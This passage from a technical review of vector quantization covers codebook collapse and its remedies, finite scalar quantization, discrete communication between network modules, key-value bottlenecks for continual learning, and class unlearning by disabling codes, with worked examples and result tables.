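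*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun et al., 2026) describes the mechanism in general terms. If a training step changes the encoder's weights by Δθ, the output for an input x moves by roughly J(x)Δθ, where J(x) holds the derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. The code that x previously selected gets no matching update unless an input in the batch selected it. Larger batches should therefore reduce collapse, because each step updates more codes. Reconstructions from a standard VQ-VAE with 64 codes improved as batch size increased, but this is indirect support, since larger batches can also help training in other ways.

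Codes can go unused even when the encoder is fixed, although Lu and colleagues call its movement the fundamental cause of collapse. In *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) drew data points from one disk and codes from another. Only 2% of the codes were used when the disks were far apart, and all of them were used when the disks coincided. A mismatch in scale can also leave codes unused. Łańcucki and colleagues found that if the codes are much longer than the encoder's outputs, nearly every output is assigned to the shortest code. In Fang and colleagues' comparison of vector, product and scalar quantization, a plain quantizer trained on the outputs of a frozen encoder used 0.2% of its 65,536 codes, or about 130.

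The broader cause is thus a mismatch between the positions of the codes and the data. It can result from poor initialization, but it can also develop as the encoder changes during training, even if the codes start in good positions.

### Measuring how much of a codebook is in use

The simplest measure is usage, the share of codes that at least one input selects. Perplexity also takes into account how evenly the inputs are spread over the codes. If a fraction pₖ of the inputs selects code k,

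perplexity = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ).

If a network uses all K codes equally, the perplexity is K, its maximum. If it uses only 100 of its 1,024 codes, each equally often, the perplexity is 100. Each selection can then carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits instead of 10, so the network loses about a third of its capacity. For a grid of 1,024 selections like the one above, the limit falls from 10,240 bits to about 6,800.

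A codebook can have high usage and still be severely collapsed. If 90% of the inputs select one code and the remaining 10% are spread evenly over the other 1,023, usage is 100%, but the perplexity is only about 2.8, or 1.5 bits per selection.

Collapse can also happen early. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026), a paper on compressing the sensor data that vehicles share, reports that by the eleventh pass through the training data, only four of 1,024 codes were still receiving significant updates, and four codes can carry at most 2 bits.

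### Better starting positions and revived codes

Łańcucki and colleagues tested three remedies on the speech recognizer described earlier. Batch normalization keeps the scale of the encoder's outputs steady. A separate learning rate lets the codes move ten times as fast as the rest of the network. Re-estimation periodically replaces the whole codebook early in training by clustering a stored sample of recent encoder outputs.

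Batch normalization alone left the perplexity at 16.5, about the same as with no remedy. Adding the faster learning rate raised it to 151, adding re-estimation instead raised it to 393, and combining all three gave 574. Error rates also fell, but they did not closely track perplexity. With batch normalization and moving averages, the recognizer reached a perplexity of only 62, but its phoneme error rate was 10.5%, almost as low as the 10.4% with re-estimation. The remedies add clustering runs and settings to tune, and Łańcucki and colleagues warn that a badly chosen learning rate or γ can make the network worse than one trained without them.

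A lighter method replaces only the dead codes. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, start each code at an encoder output from a random training image. If the quantizer selects a code fewer than a threshold number of times over ten batches, they move it to an average of recent encoder outputs. A threshold of 2 worked best. These resets raised perplexity and lowered reconstruction error in both architectures they tested.

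An older way to revive unused codes, from the 1980 algorithm of Linde, Buzo and Gray, is to split a heavily used code into two slightly different copies, one of which replaces an unused code. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, switched this splitting off in a model that estimates depth from photographs. The share of its 4,096 codes in use fell from 99% to 0.78%, or about 32 codes. The model's error rose by only about 5%, from 0.468 to 0.490, but its depth maps developed jagged edges.

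Reviving an unused code takes little computation, but each reset during training makes the code's index stand for a different vector. Anyone who wants to log codes or train another network on them has to wait until the resets have stopped.

Many designers also shorten the code vectors. Reyhanian and Wiskott got their best reconstructions with 8 numbers per code and their worst with 128, though quality dropped sharply below 8. A code's length doesn't affect how many bits its index carries, so short codes seem to help mainly by making training easier. Lu and colleagues' results also suggest this, because with their repairs keeping all codes in use, codes of 64 numbers gave better reconstructions than codes of 3.

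### Moving the whole codebook at once

Another group of repairs makes sure that every update reaches every code. The first of the two methods that Lu and colleagues propose, NS-VQ, pulls the unselected codes toward the encoder's output as well, with a strength that falls off with distance:

exp(−‖z − eⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

The width σ has to shrink during training, or the codes would keep moving closer together. Lu and colleagues start 2σ² at 1 and multiply it by 0.9 after each pass through the data, which adds a schedule to tune.

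*Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (2024) introduces SimVQ, which links the codes through shared parameters. SimVQ fills the codebook with random vectors, freezes them, and multiplies them all by one learned matrix W. The quantizer chooses among the products. In one dimension, W is a single number w. If the frozen codes are 1, 2 and 3 and a training step raises w from 1 to 1.1, the usable codes become 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3, even if the batch selected only one of them. The original codes have to stay frozen because, when the researchers trained them along with W, they could again move toward the data individually, and the codebook could collapse.

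Lu and colleagues point out that the usable codes in the one-dimensional case always keep the proportions 1 : 2 : 3, even though the best positions for the data may have quite different proportions. Their second method, TransVQ, therefore replaces the matrix with a small transformer block. The block treats each frozen code as a token, passes the codes through one attention layer and a small MLP, and outputs the usable codebook. Training uses the ordinary codebook loss and changes only the block's weights. Changing those weights moves all the codes and, unlike changing a single matrix, can also alter their relative positions.

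Lu and colleagues say that TransVQ can still reach the k-means solution, in which every code is the average of the vectors that select it. However, their proof covers only codes that move independently and data whose distribution doesn't change. For TransVQ, the claim depends on the block being flexible enough.

They compared the methods on photographs of celebrities. The table gives results for their largest codebook at two code lengths. It measures quality by rFID, where lower is better. rFID compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from the original and reconstructed images.

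| Method | rFID, 3 numbers per code | rFID, 64 numbers per code | Usage, 64 numbers per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-FC (short, normalized codes) | 17.57 | 26.00 | 0% |
| VQGAN-EMA (moving averages) | 17.93 | 19.39 | 100% |
| SimVQ | 21.69 | 14.37 | 100% |
| NS-VQ | 16.89 | 14.01 | 100% |
| TransVQ | 17.35 | 13.70 | 100% |

The 0% is a rounded figure. SimVQ was the worst of these methods when codes had three numbers and close to the best when they had 64. This fits the objection to SimVQ, because its matrix has only nine adjustable numbers in the first case and 4,096 in the second. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, TransVQ had an rFID of 0.432 and SimVQ 0.551 after only four passes through the data. TransVQ needs extra computation during training. Replacing its transformer block with a two-layer MLP made it much faster and slightly less accurate.

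In *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply the codebook by one matrix that mixes the coordinates and another that mixes the codes. A full code-mixing matrix grows with the square of the number of codes and would have 4.3 billion entries for 65,536 codes, so they build it from two much thinner matrices. The transform doesn't depend on the input, so after training a program can compute the final codes once, store them, and look them up like any others.

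### Finite scalar quantization

Mentzer and colleagues avoid learning a codebook. In their method, finite scalar quantization (FSQ), the encoder outputs a vector of usually fewer than ten numbers. The quantizer maps each number into a fixed range and rounds it to the nearest of a few levels.

When each of three coordinates has three levels, the squeezing function is tanh and the levels are −1, 0 and 1. The vector (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) becomes about (0.29, −0.83, 0.66) and rounds to (0, −1, 1). There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible results, which form an implicit codebook. Adding 1 to each rounded coordinate gives (1, 0, 2), so this result's number in the codebook is 1 + 0 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 19. The coordinates can have different numbers of levels. Levels of 8, 5, 5 and 5 give 1,000 codes, close to the 1,024 of a 10-bit codebook, and levels of 7, 5, 5, 5 and 5 give 4,375.

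FSQ's rounding is close to what Zeng and colleagues did in 1993 with two levels per unit, and to the three-level rounding that Koul and colleagues applied to game-playing networks. FSQ still needs the straight-through estimator, but it has no codebook loss, commitment loss or dead codes to revive. A learned codebook of 4,096 codes with 512 numbers each would have about two million parameters, while FSQ's grid has none. Because the grid is fixed, it can't lag behind the encoder during training. The reconstruction loss by itself encourages the encoder to spread its outputs over the grid.

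In image generation, FSQ used all of its codes and an ordinary learned codebook used 81%, but image quality was nearly the same (an FID of 4.53 for FSQ and 4.51 for the learned codebook, where lower is better). FSQ was slightly worse at estimating depth, dividing images into objects, and coloring black-and-white photographs. Its advantage appeared with large codebooks, where it used over 32,000 of about 65,000 codes, while the learned codebook never used more than about 1,000, whatever its size.

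FSQ fixes its codes on a grid, so it cannot place them where the data are. Mentzer and colleagues argue that the encoder and decoder can make up for this by reshaping the data to fit the grid. Learned codes reconstructed images marginally better than FSQ when the codebook was small enough for ordinary vector quantization to train properly. FSQ also gave worse results when coordinates had fewer than five levels.

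### Full use is not the same as a good fit

Fang and colleagues (2026) compared quantizers to test how much the position of the codes matters. They froze the encoder of a trained image model, swapped in one quantizer after another, each with 65,536 possible codes, and let the decoder adapt to each. Their own method adds a loss that measures the gap between the distributions of the codes and the encoder's outputs. The loss's gradient moves only the codes, including those that no input has selected.

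| Quantizer | Usage | Quantization error | rFID after the decoder adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learned codebook | 0.2% | 0.422 | 5.05 |
| With dead-code revival | 13.5% | 0.280 | 1.38 |
| With moving averages | 65.5% | 0.217 | 0.99 |
| FSQ | 100% | 0.272 | 1.23 |
| With distribution matching | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.86 |

FSQ used every code but still had a larger quantization error than a learned codebook that left a third of its codes unused. Across all 13 quantizers in the study, quantization error had a rank correlation of 0.996 with rFID, compared with −0.54 for usage. Fang and colleagues also prove that the codebook with the smallest possible error uses all its codes, except when fewer codes could represent the data perfectly. But a codebook that uses all its codes can still have an error far above the minimum. Usage is therefore a good measure for detecting collapse but a poor one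 for choosing between codebooks that have not collapsed.

The setup probably puts FSQ at a disadvantage, because FSQ relies on the encoder reshaping its outputs to fit the grid, and here the encoder was frozen. Learned codebooks, meanwhile, didn't have to keep up with a changing encoder. TransVQ was not among the 13, and Lu and colleagues left FSQ out of their own tests, so these studies don't establish whether TransVQ or FSQ is better. In the vehicle study, where the whole network trained together, SimVQ balanced accuracy and bandwidth better than FSQ. FSQ still takes the least compute to run, since it rounds a few numbers, while a learned codebook has to find the nearest of thousands of vectors.

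Lu and colleagues ask why a codebook should be trained along with the network. Many models start with a codebook from k-means clustering and update it throughout training. It would take less computation to train an ordinary autoencoder, freeze it, and cluster its outputs once. They know of no study that explains why training with the quantizer in place should work better. One possible reason is the regularizing effect that Wu and Flierl describe, which would make the encoder's outputs easier to cluster. This explanation fits the 1993 results of Zeng and colleagues, whose networks did worse when thresholds were added only after training.

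## Discrete codes for generalization and continual learning, 2021 to 2024

The codebooks in the previous section sit in the middle of an autoencoder and compress its input. From 2021, researchers also put codebooks between the parts of larger networks and used them as memory addresses. They hoped the networks would perform better on data unlike their training data and learn new classes without losing old ones.

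### Modules that exchange codes

Many networks consist of modules that compute separately and send each other vectors. In a transformer, the modules are the token positions, and attention carries the messages. In a graph neural network, each node holds a vector for one object, and messages travel along the edges between nodes. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) proposed that modules generalize better if they exchange codes instead of continuous vectors. The paper compares codes to words, since two people can both use the word "cat" even though they have had different experiences with cats. In an unfamiliar situation, a module may receive continuous vectors unlike any it saw in training. With a codebook, every part of a message comes from a known list, although the combination may be new.

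The quantizer cuts each message into G segments and replaces each segment with the nearest of L codes. All segments and all modules share one codebook. With the four-code example from the first section and three segments, the message (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9) becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). There are L^G possible messages, or 4³ = 64 in this example. The training loss is the task loss plus the segment average of the VQ-VAE's codebook and commitment losses.

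In transformers, Liu and colleagues quantized the output of attention in the last two layers before adding it to the residual stream. In graph networks, they quantized the sum of the messages arriving at each node. The modules' own vectors stayed continuous in both cases.

### What the theory covers

Two theorems in the paper compare the average of a bounded quantity, such as the loss, over n training examples with its expected value on new examples from the same source. The theorem for codes looks at one message at a time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every message is at most

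α√((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n),

where α is the largest value the quantity can take. All vectors that produce the same message lead to the same result, so the only uncertainty is how often each message occurs. Without codes, the proof has to cover the space of m-dimensional vectors with small balls, and the bound becomes

α√((m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n) + ς̄R/√n.

R is the maximum vector length, and ς̄ reflects how fast the quantity can change inside a ball. The paper's example has 15 segments, 30 codes and, for the continuous case, vectors of about 100,000 numbers. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.05α with codes. Without them, its first term alone is about 7.7α, which makes the bound useless because the gap can never exceed α.

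These numbers overstate the advantage, because a single message usually contributes very little to the total loss. A further theorem in the appendix covers the total loss, but its bound contains L^G instead of G ln L. In the example, L^G is about 10²², so the bound would be informative only with more than 10²² training examples. The corresponding number without codes is even larger, so neither bound is useful in practice at this size. Both theorems also assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, while the hypothesis is about examples that don't, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

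### Results with fixed and adjustable codebooks

Several of the experiments changed the data between training and testing. In one, graph networks learned to predict the movements of five objects that block each other, then had to do the same with three or two objects. In another, modular recurrent networks learned to add up numbers followed by a gap, then had to handle gaps of a different length. Quantized messages gave better results in both cases.

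In eight Atari games, graph networks predicted the next frame from a different starting point than in training. Average scores were higher with discrete codes in all eight, rising in Pong from 0.144 to 0.297. The paper describes six of the improvements as statistically significant and two as marginal, but only five of its p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for Boxing is 0.69, which is no evidence of an improvement.

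The transformers answered questions about pictures of colored shapes. The table gives their accuracy.

| Network | Questions about one object | About two objects | About three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous messages | 97.8% | 76.0% | 57.3% |
| One segment | 98.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| 8 segments | 98.8% | 88.0% | 62.7% |
| 16 segments | 98.0% | 84.0% | 61.3% |

The gain is largest for questions that require comparing objects, where communication between positions matters most. It also depends on what is quantized. In the recurrent networks, quantizing the inputs or the state updates helped much less than quantizing the messages. In the graph networks, quantizing each edge before the sum gave significantly worse and highly variable results. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which communication matters and has a natural discrete description, so the results support the hypothesis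 for tasks of this kind. They expect no benefit where modules have little to communicate.

A fixed codebook gives every message the same capacity, whether the scene is simple or crowded. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, therefore gave the network a pool of N quantizers with different numbers of segments and codes. Each quantizer t has a learned key vector kₜ. A small network f turns the message h into a query, and the probability of choosing quantizer t is proportional to exp(kₜ·f(h)). The loss includes a penalty proportional to Gₜ ln Lₜ, where Gₜ is the number of segments and Lₜ is the number of codes per segment. A larger quantizer therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the other terms by more than it adds to the penalty. Gₜ ln Lₜ is 2.8 for one segment with 16 codes, which carries 4 bits, and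 22.2 for four segments with 256 codes each, which carry 32 bits.

The bound for this method contains the average of √(Gₜ ln Lₜ) over the training examples, so it improves if most examples can use small quantizers. It also contains a term that grows with √(N/n), so the pool can't be arbitrarily large.

At least one of the two adjustable versions outperformed the fixed quantizer in seven of eight prediction tasks, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In the eighth, Ms. Pac-Man, the score fell from 0.135 to below 0.06. In two games with cooperating agents, the adjustable versions matched or outperformed a fixed quantizer with one segment and 16 codes. They could use up to eight times as many bits as that baseline, so some of the gain may come from extra capacity rather than from adjusting it. Performance also improved in some tasks when the pool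 included an option to send the continuous vector unchanged.

The same experiments weaken the 2021 result. The fixed quantizer beat continuous messages in only five of the eight tasks. It did worse in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, two games where the earlier paper had reported gains. Scores differ considerably between the two papers, so the set-ups probably differed too, but the benefit of codes evidently depends on such details.

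### Catastrophic forgetting and a memory with fixed keys

A network trained on one task and then on another often loses most of what it learned from the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve both tasks, and gradient descent changes them to fit the new data without preserving the old predictions. Continual learning is training on a changing stream of data while avoiding this loss. Common methods replay stored examples, penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or reserve separate weights for each task. Most of these methods need a signal marking when one task ends and the next begins.

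Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, used codebooks to confine each update to a small part of the network. Their network classifies an image in five steps:

1. A frozen encoder, trained earlier on other data, turns the image into a vector. For one common encoder, ResNet-50, this vector has 2,048 numbers.
2. Fixed random matrices project the vector to C short vectors, called heads. The main experiments used 256 heads of 14 numbers each.
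3. For each head, a quantizer finds the nearest key in a codebook that belongs to that head alone and has 4,096 keys.
4. Each key has a value attached, which is a vector with one number for each class. The program looks up the value of the selected key.
5. A decoder without any weights averages the 256 values and converts the result into class probabilities with the softmax function.

Before training, moving averages spread the keys over the encoder's outputs for unlabeled images. The keys then stay fixed, and training changes only the values. Because keys and values are separate, training can change what the decoder receives without changing which inputs select a code. In a VQ-VAE, a single vector determines both, so training it for one purpose affects the other.

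If p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is (p − y)/C for each retrieved value and zero for every other value. Suppose there are two classes and one codebook (C = 1), and an image retrieves the value (0, 0). The prediction is 50% for each class. If the image belongs to the first class, the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), and a step size of 0.3 changes the value to (0.15, −0.15). Predictions for images that retrieve other keys do not change.

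With 256 codebooks, an old image may share some keys with new ones, and training on the new images can then change the shared part of the old image's average. On the ResNet-50 features, training retrieved most values between 10,000 and 150,000 times. Each image passed through the network 2,000 times, so most keys matched between 5 and 75 images. About 28% of the keys matched none. The method therefore limits interference between old and new images but doesn't prevent it.

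Many optimizers use momentum, a running average of past gradients, so they keep changing a parameter after its current gradient becomes zero. Träuble and colleagues avoided this by using plain gradient descent without momentum.

### The theorem about shifted inputs

Träuble and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss when the inputs shift after training. Let f be the trained classifier, ℓ its loss, and g a random change to the input x, such as noise or different lighting. With probability at least 1 − δ,

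E[ℓ(f(g(x)), y)] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + c√(2 ln(2e/δ) / n) + B(f) + H(f).

In words, the expected loss on shifted inputs is at most the training loss, plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples n grows, plus the effect of the shift, plus a penalty for the complexity of the model. The penalty H(f) is zero for the bottleneck and applies only to models without it. The shift term is

B(f) = (1/n) Σₖ,ᵧ nₖ,ᵧ E[ℓ(f(g(x)), y) − ℓ(f(x), y) | x in cell k, with label y],

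where nₖ,ᵧ is the number of training examples in cell k with label y. A cell here contains all inputs that select the same key in every codebook. If the shift never moves an input out of its cell, g(x) retrieves the same values as x. Then f(g(x)) = f(x), every difference in the sum is zero, and B(f) = 0. An ordinary network has no such guarantee, because its output can change with any change in the input.

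The constant c doesn't depend on n, but in the proof it can grow with the square root of the number of labels times the number of key combinations. With 256 heads and 4,096 keys per head, there are 2³⁰⁷² combinations, so nearly every image probably has its own. In that case, the second term doesn't become small and the bound guarantees little. The theorem also doesn't account for the order of the training data. The update rule protects against forgetting by leaving unretrieved values unchanged.

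### When the condition fails

The shift term stays at zero only while inputs keep their keys. The point (0.51, 0.2) in the four-code example is 0.01 from a boundary, so a shift of 0.02 can move it into the next cell. If the old value gives the correct class a probability of 95% and the value in the next cell gives it 5%, the loss (the negative logarithm of this probability) rises from 0.05 to 3.00. The shift term is then about 0.03 if 1% of inputs cross a boundary this way, and about 0.88 if 30% do. The neighboring key may also have a value that training has never changed, in which case the prediction contains no information about the class.

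Using many codebooks makes the damage more gradual. If one key changes, only one of the 256 averaged values is replaced, though even one change violates the theorem's condition. Random projections also help, because each one reduces the encoder's 2,048 dimensions to 14 and is unaffected by shifts in the directions it discards. But the 256 projections have 3,584 dimensions in total, more than the encoder's 2,048, so almost every shift changes the input to some heads. Those heads keep the same keys only if the shift is too small to move their inputs across a boundary.

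Träuble and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the images or to the encoder's outputs. Accuracy barely changed until the noise level exceeded 0.1, by which point the images were nearly unrecognizable. This is good evidence of robustness to noise, but weaker evidence of robustness to systematic changes, such as a new camera or image style, which can push many inputs in the same direction.

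A different failure occurs when the frozen encoder does not separate two classes. If images from both classes select the same keys, the bottleneck retrieves the same values and makes the same prediction for both, however those values are trained. If one class arrives after the other, its updates overwrite those of the earlier class. The shift term can still be zero, because the problem appears in the training loss.

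### The kinship with sparse distributed memory

The idea of pairing fixed addresses with changeable contents is older than deep learning. Pentti Kanerva introduced sparse distributed memory in 1988 as a model of human long-term memory. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes it as a network with two weight matrices and very many hidden units. The first matrix holds the units' addresses, which are fixed and may be set at random, and the second holds their contents, which can change.

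To store an item, the memory activates every unit whose address is close enough to the item's address and adds the item's value to each unit's contents. To read, it activates the units near a query and sums their contents. Suppose five empty units have addresses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and each is activated by any address within a distance of 1. Writing +1 at 1.2 adds 1 to the units at 1 and 2. Writing −1 at 2.6 subtracts 1 from the units at 2 and 3. The unit at 2 now holds 0 because the two items cancel there. A query at 1.4 activates the units at 1 and 2 and returns 1 + 0 = +1, the value of the nearer item.

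The addresses in Kanerva's memory correspond to the bottleneck's keys, and the contents to its values. In both designs, a new item changes only a few places in memory, and many places contribute to each answer. Kanerva's memory selects these places by activating all the units in a neighborhood, while the bottleneck selects exactly one key in each of many separate codebooks. The bottleneck also adjusts its values by gradient descent instead of adding items to them.

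*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023) turned Kanerva's memory into a trainable network called SDMLP. Only the k most active hidden units respond to each input, for example 10 out of 10,000. Its addresses are trainable, unlike the keys of the bottleneck.

They ran into a problem much like codebook collapse. Some units never became active, which left fewer in use, so new tasks overwrote more of what the network had learned from old ones. They solved this by letting all units respond at the start of training and gradually reducing the number that could. They also found that momentum kept changing inactive units using outdated gradients, which put many of them out of use and made forgetting worse. Like Träuble and colleagues, they used gradient descent without momentum.

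### Learning ten classes two at a time

Träuble and colleagues first demonstrated their method on points in a plane, drawn from eight classes in separate regions. Training went through four stages of 1,000 steps, each with 100 examples from two new classes. A linear classifier and a network with 32 hidden units both overfitted to the newest classes and lost the earlier ones. A bottleneck with 400 key-value pairs, its keys placed at random in the plane, learned the new classes and kept the old ones. Splitting the 400 pairs into 20 codebooks of 20 worked equally well. This is an easy case for the method because the points' coordinates already separate the classes.

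The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, divided into five splits of two classes each. Training ran for 2,000 epochs, or passes through the data, on each split in turn. The network couldn't revisit old images and received no signal when the classes changed. Five runs used different random divisions. Linear classifiers and a network with 128 hidden units, trained on the same frozen encoders, forgot severely.

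Bricken and colleagues had run the same test with an encoder called ConvMixer. The table combines results from the two papers.

| Method, all with the ConvMixer encoder | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units | 21% |
| The same with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 65% |
| SDMLP | 71% |
| Key-value bottleneck | 77.3% |
| FlyModel | 82% |
| SDMLP with EWC | 86% |
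| Network trained on all ten classes together | 93% |

Träuble and colleagues exclude the two methods that beat theirs. One uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. They exclude it because it must be told where tasks begin and end. The other, FlyModel, imitates the circuit that fruit flies use to learn smells, and Bricken and colleagues regard it as another form of sparse distributed memory. Träuble and colleagues exclude it because it had trained on each split for only one epoch. When they trained it for 2,000 epochs, it forgot nearly everything.

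The objection to EWC is fair, since a real stream of data may have no marked task boundaries. The objection to FlyModel is weaker, because Bricken and colleagues chose 2,000 epochs to encourage forgetting, and someone who wants an accurate classifier could stop after one.

Most distinctively, the order of training hardly mattered. The bottleneck reached almost the same accuracy whether the classes arrived one, two or five at a time or all together. The values it learned from pairs of classes differed by only 2–3% on average from those it learned from all the classes together. However, its 77.3% accuracy is well below the 93% of an unrestricted network trained on everything at once. Part of the benefit also comes from the bottleneck's size, as it has about 10.5 million trainable parameters, compared with about 20,000 for a linear classifier on ResNet-50 features.

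The method's accuracy depended heavily on the features it received from the encoder. Final accuracy was 91.3% with CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and 81.5% with a ResNet-50 trained on labeled images. With SwAV and DINO, two encoders trained without labels, it was 66.3% and 62.5%. The SwAV and DINO features came from an earlier layer, so these results aren't a fair ranking of the encoders.

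Varying the size of the codebooks gave some support to the proposed mechanism. Accuracy fell only slightly with a quarter of the key-value pairs. With 256 or fewer pairs per codebook, more classes had to share keys, and training on the classes in sequence began to give different results from training on them all together. Keys with too few dimensions also caused unwanted sharing, and 8 to 12 dimensions worked best.

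The method also worked with many more classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes in 500 splits, the CLIP version reached 49.0% accuracy when trained on the classes in sequence and 49.9% when trained on all of them together. On CIFAR-100, it reached 64%, compared with 43% for SDMLP, but much of this difference may be due to its stronger encoder.

### Frozen keys for text

Diera, Galke and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, put the same kind of memory on top of BERT, a language model that encodes text for tasks such as classification. Averaging BERT's token vectors before quantization lost too much information, and accuracy on posts from 20 newsgroups was 56% at best. Quantizing each token's vector and then averaging the retrieved values raised accuracy to 78%, compared with 72% for a simple classifier on frozen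 BERT and 84% for a fully retrained BERT.

They then compared three ways of placing the keys. "Oracle" keys came from the text of all the tasks, which a real system wouldn't have in advance. Generic keys came from Wikipedia, and incremental keys changed at the start of each task to fit its text. The table shows average accuracy after the last task for three kinds of sequence: reviews from ten product categories, ten pairs of newsgroups, and four different language tasks.

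| Method | Product categories | Newsgroups | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully retrained BERT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 62.1% |
| Frozen BERT with a trained output layer | 87.4% | 96.4% | 71.9% |
| Best specialized method | 88.7% | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Bottleneck, oracle keys | 83.9% | 97.1% | 69.7% |
| Bottleneck, generic keys | 82.1% | 96.3% | 68.8% |
| Bottleneck, incremental keys | 81.0% | 59.7% | 58.1% |

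The results with incremental keys show why the keys must stay fixed. When the keys move to suit a new task, the network matches old texts to different keys and retrieves values that were fitted to other texts. On the newsgroups, accuracy on a task fell by an average of 28 percentage points as the network learned later tasks with incremental keys, compared with 0.1 points with oracle keys. Generic keys worked almost as well as oracle keys, so a large general collection of text seems to be enough to set the keys.

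The bottleneck added little in these tests. In the second and third sequences, most methods had a separate output layer for each task and were given the task each test text belonged to. With that help, a frozen BERT without a codebook did about as well. On the product reviews, the bottleneck did worse than every other method in the table. All the product categories have the same two labels, positive and negative, so what a network learns about one category can help with the next. Diera and colleagues suggest that tying knowledge to particular keys hinders this transfer.

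A harder test had a single output layer and no information about the task. The network learned eight categories of news articles one at a time, from 100 examples each. The bottleneck with generic keys ended at about 81% accuracy, a method that replays old examples at 17%, and frozen BERT with an ordinary classifier at 3%. However, the categories are so unequal that a network recognizing only the two largest would also score about 81%, so the result doesn't show how well the bottleneck learned the other six. Those two make up about 49% and 32% of the test articles, based on the scores of the ordinary classifier, which apparently assigned every article to the newest category after each step.

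On a version with 52 categories, the bottleneck reached 48% with oracle keys and 45% with generic ones, while always choosing the largest category would give about 42%. The bottleneck clearly forgot less than the other methods, but these scores are weak evidence that it retained many categories. The optimizer may have contributed to the low scores. Diera and colleagues used AdamW, which in its usual form can change values that the current texts didn't retrieve, because it has momentum and shrinks parameters at each step.

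Later work on larger language models kept the local updates but dropped the strict choice of a single code. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses memory layers, which combine a few of their many slots for each token. Training on new facts updates only the slots that these facts activate strongly relative to their use on the original training data. When compared with two other methods that had learned the new facts equally well, this one reduced the score on a set of older questions by 11%, against 71% for LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, and 89% for training all the weights. Much of the protection against forgetting thus seems to come from updating few parameters at a time, which is easy with a codebook but also possible without one.

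*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to pretrained models and compares two methods of choosing which slots to update. The newer method preserved old abilities better when the new data gave only a weak learning signal, but the balance between keeping old knowledge and acquiring new varied by task.

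## Unlearning by removing codes, 2023 to 2024

In a key-value bottleneck, training on an image changes only the values that the image retrieves. This suggests that disabling the values a class of images retrieves could delete the model's knowledge of that class.

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the rest. For example, people may want their photographs removed from a face-recognition system, or developers may want to remove corrupted examples. The surest method is to train a new model on the retain set alone, but doing this for every request takes too much computation.

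Deleting knowledge, such as one person's face, from ordinary weights is hard because each training example changes many weights, and each weight affects the output for many inputs. A common shortcut is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves, for a simple linear model, that the result depends on the order of the original training. Two models that learned the same data in different orders diverge exponentially during gradient ascent, so after enough steps they can't both be close to the model that retraining without the forget set would have produced.

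### Disabling the pairs that a class uses

Shah, Träuble and colleagues (2023), in *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, first released as *Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, applied the idea to the bottleneck described in the previous section. Their method removes a whole class in three steps:

1. Pass training images of the class through the trained model.
2. Record which key-value pairs the quantizer selects.
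3. Set the distance to the chosen keys to infinity, so that the quantizer never selects them again.

The procedure involves no retraining. An image that used to select a disabled key now selects the nearest key still available. One version passes all the training images of the class through the model and disables the pairs they select most often. The other uses a random sample of those images and disables every pair that any image in the sample selects.

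Suppose one codebook has keys at 1, 1.2 and 3 on a line. The values for the keys at 1 and 1.2 were trained on cat images, and the value for the key at 3 was trained on dog images. The model matches a cat image at 1.05 to the nearest key, which is at 1. If the operator disables only that key, the model uses the key at 1.2 and still answers "cat". If the operator disables both keys, the model uses the key at 3 and answers "dog".

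For this reason, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the method isn't suited to forgetting single images. In a face recognizer that treats each person as a class, it could remove a person but not a single photograph of that person.

### Accuracy, damage and compute

The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and LACUNA-100, a set of photographs of 100 celebrities, with one class per celebrity. In most tests, the researchers removed the class the model recognized best. For comparison, they put a single linear layer on the same frozen encoders and applied existing unlearning methods to that layer. These included NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set.

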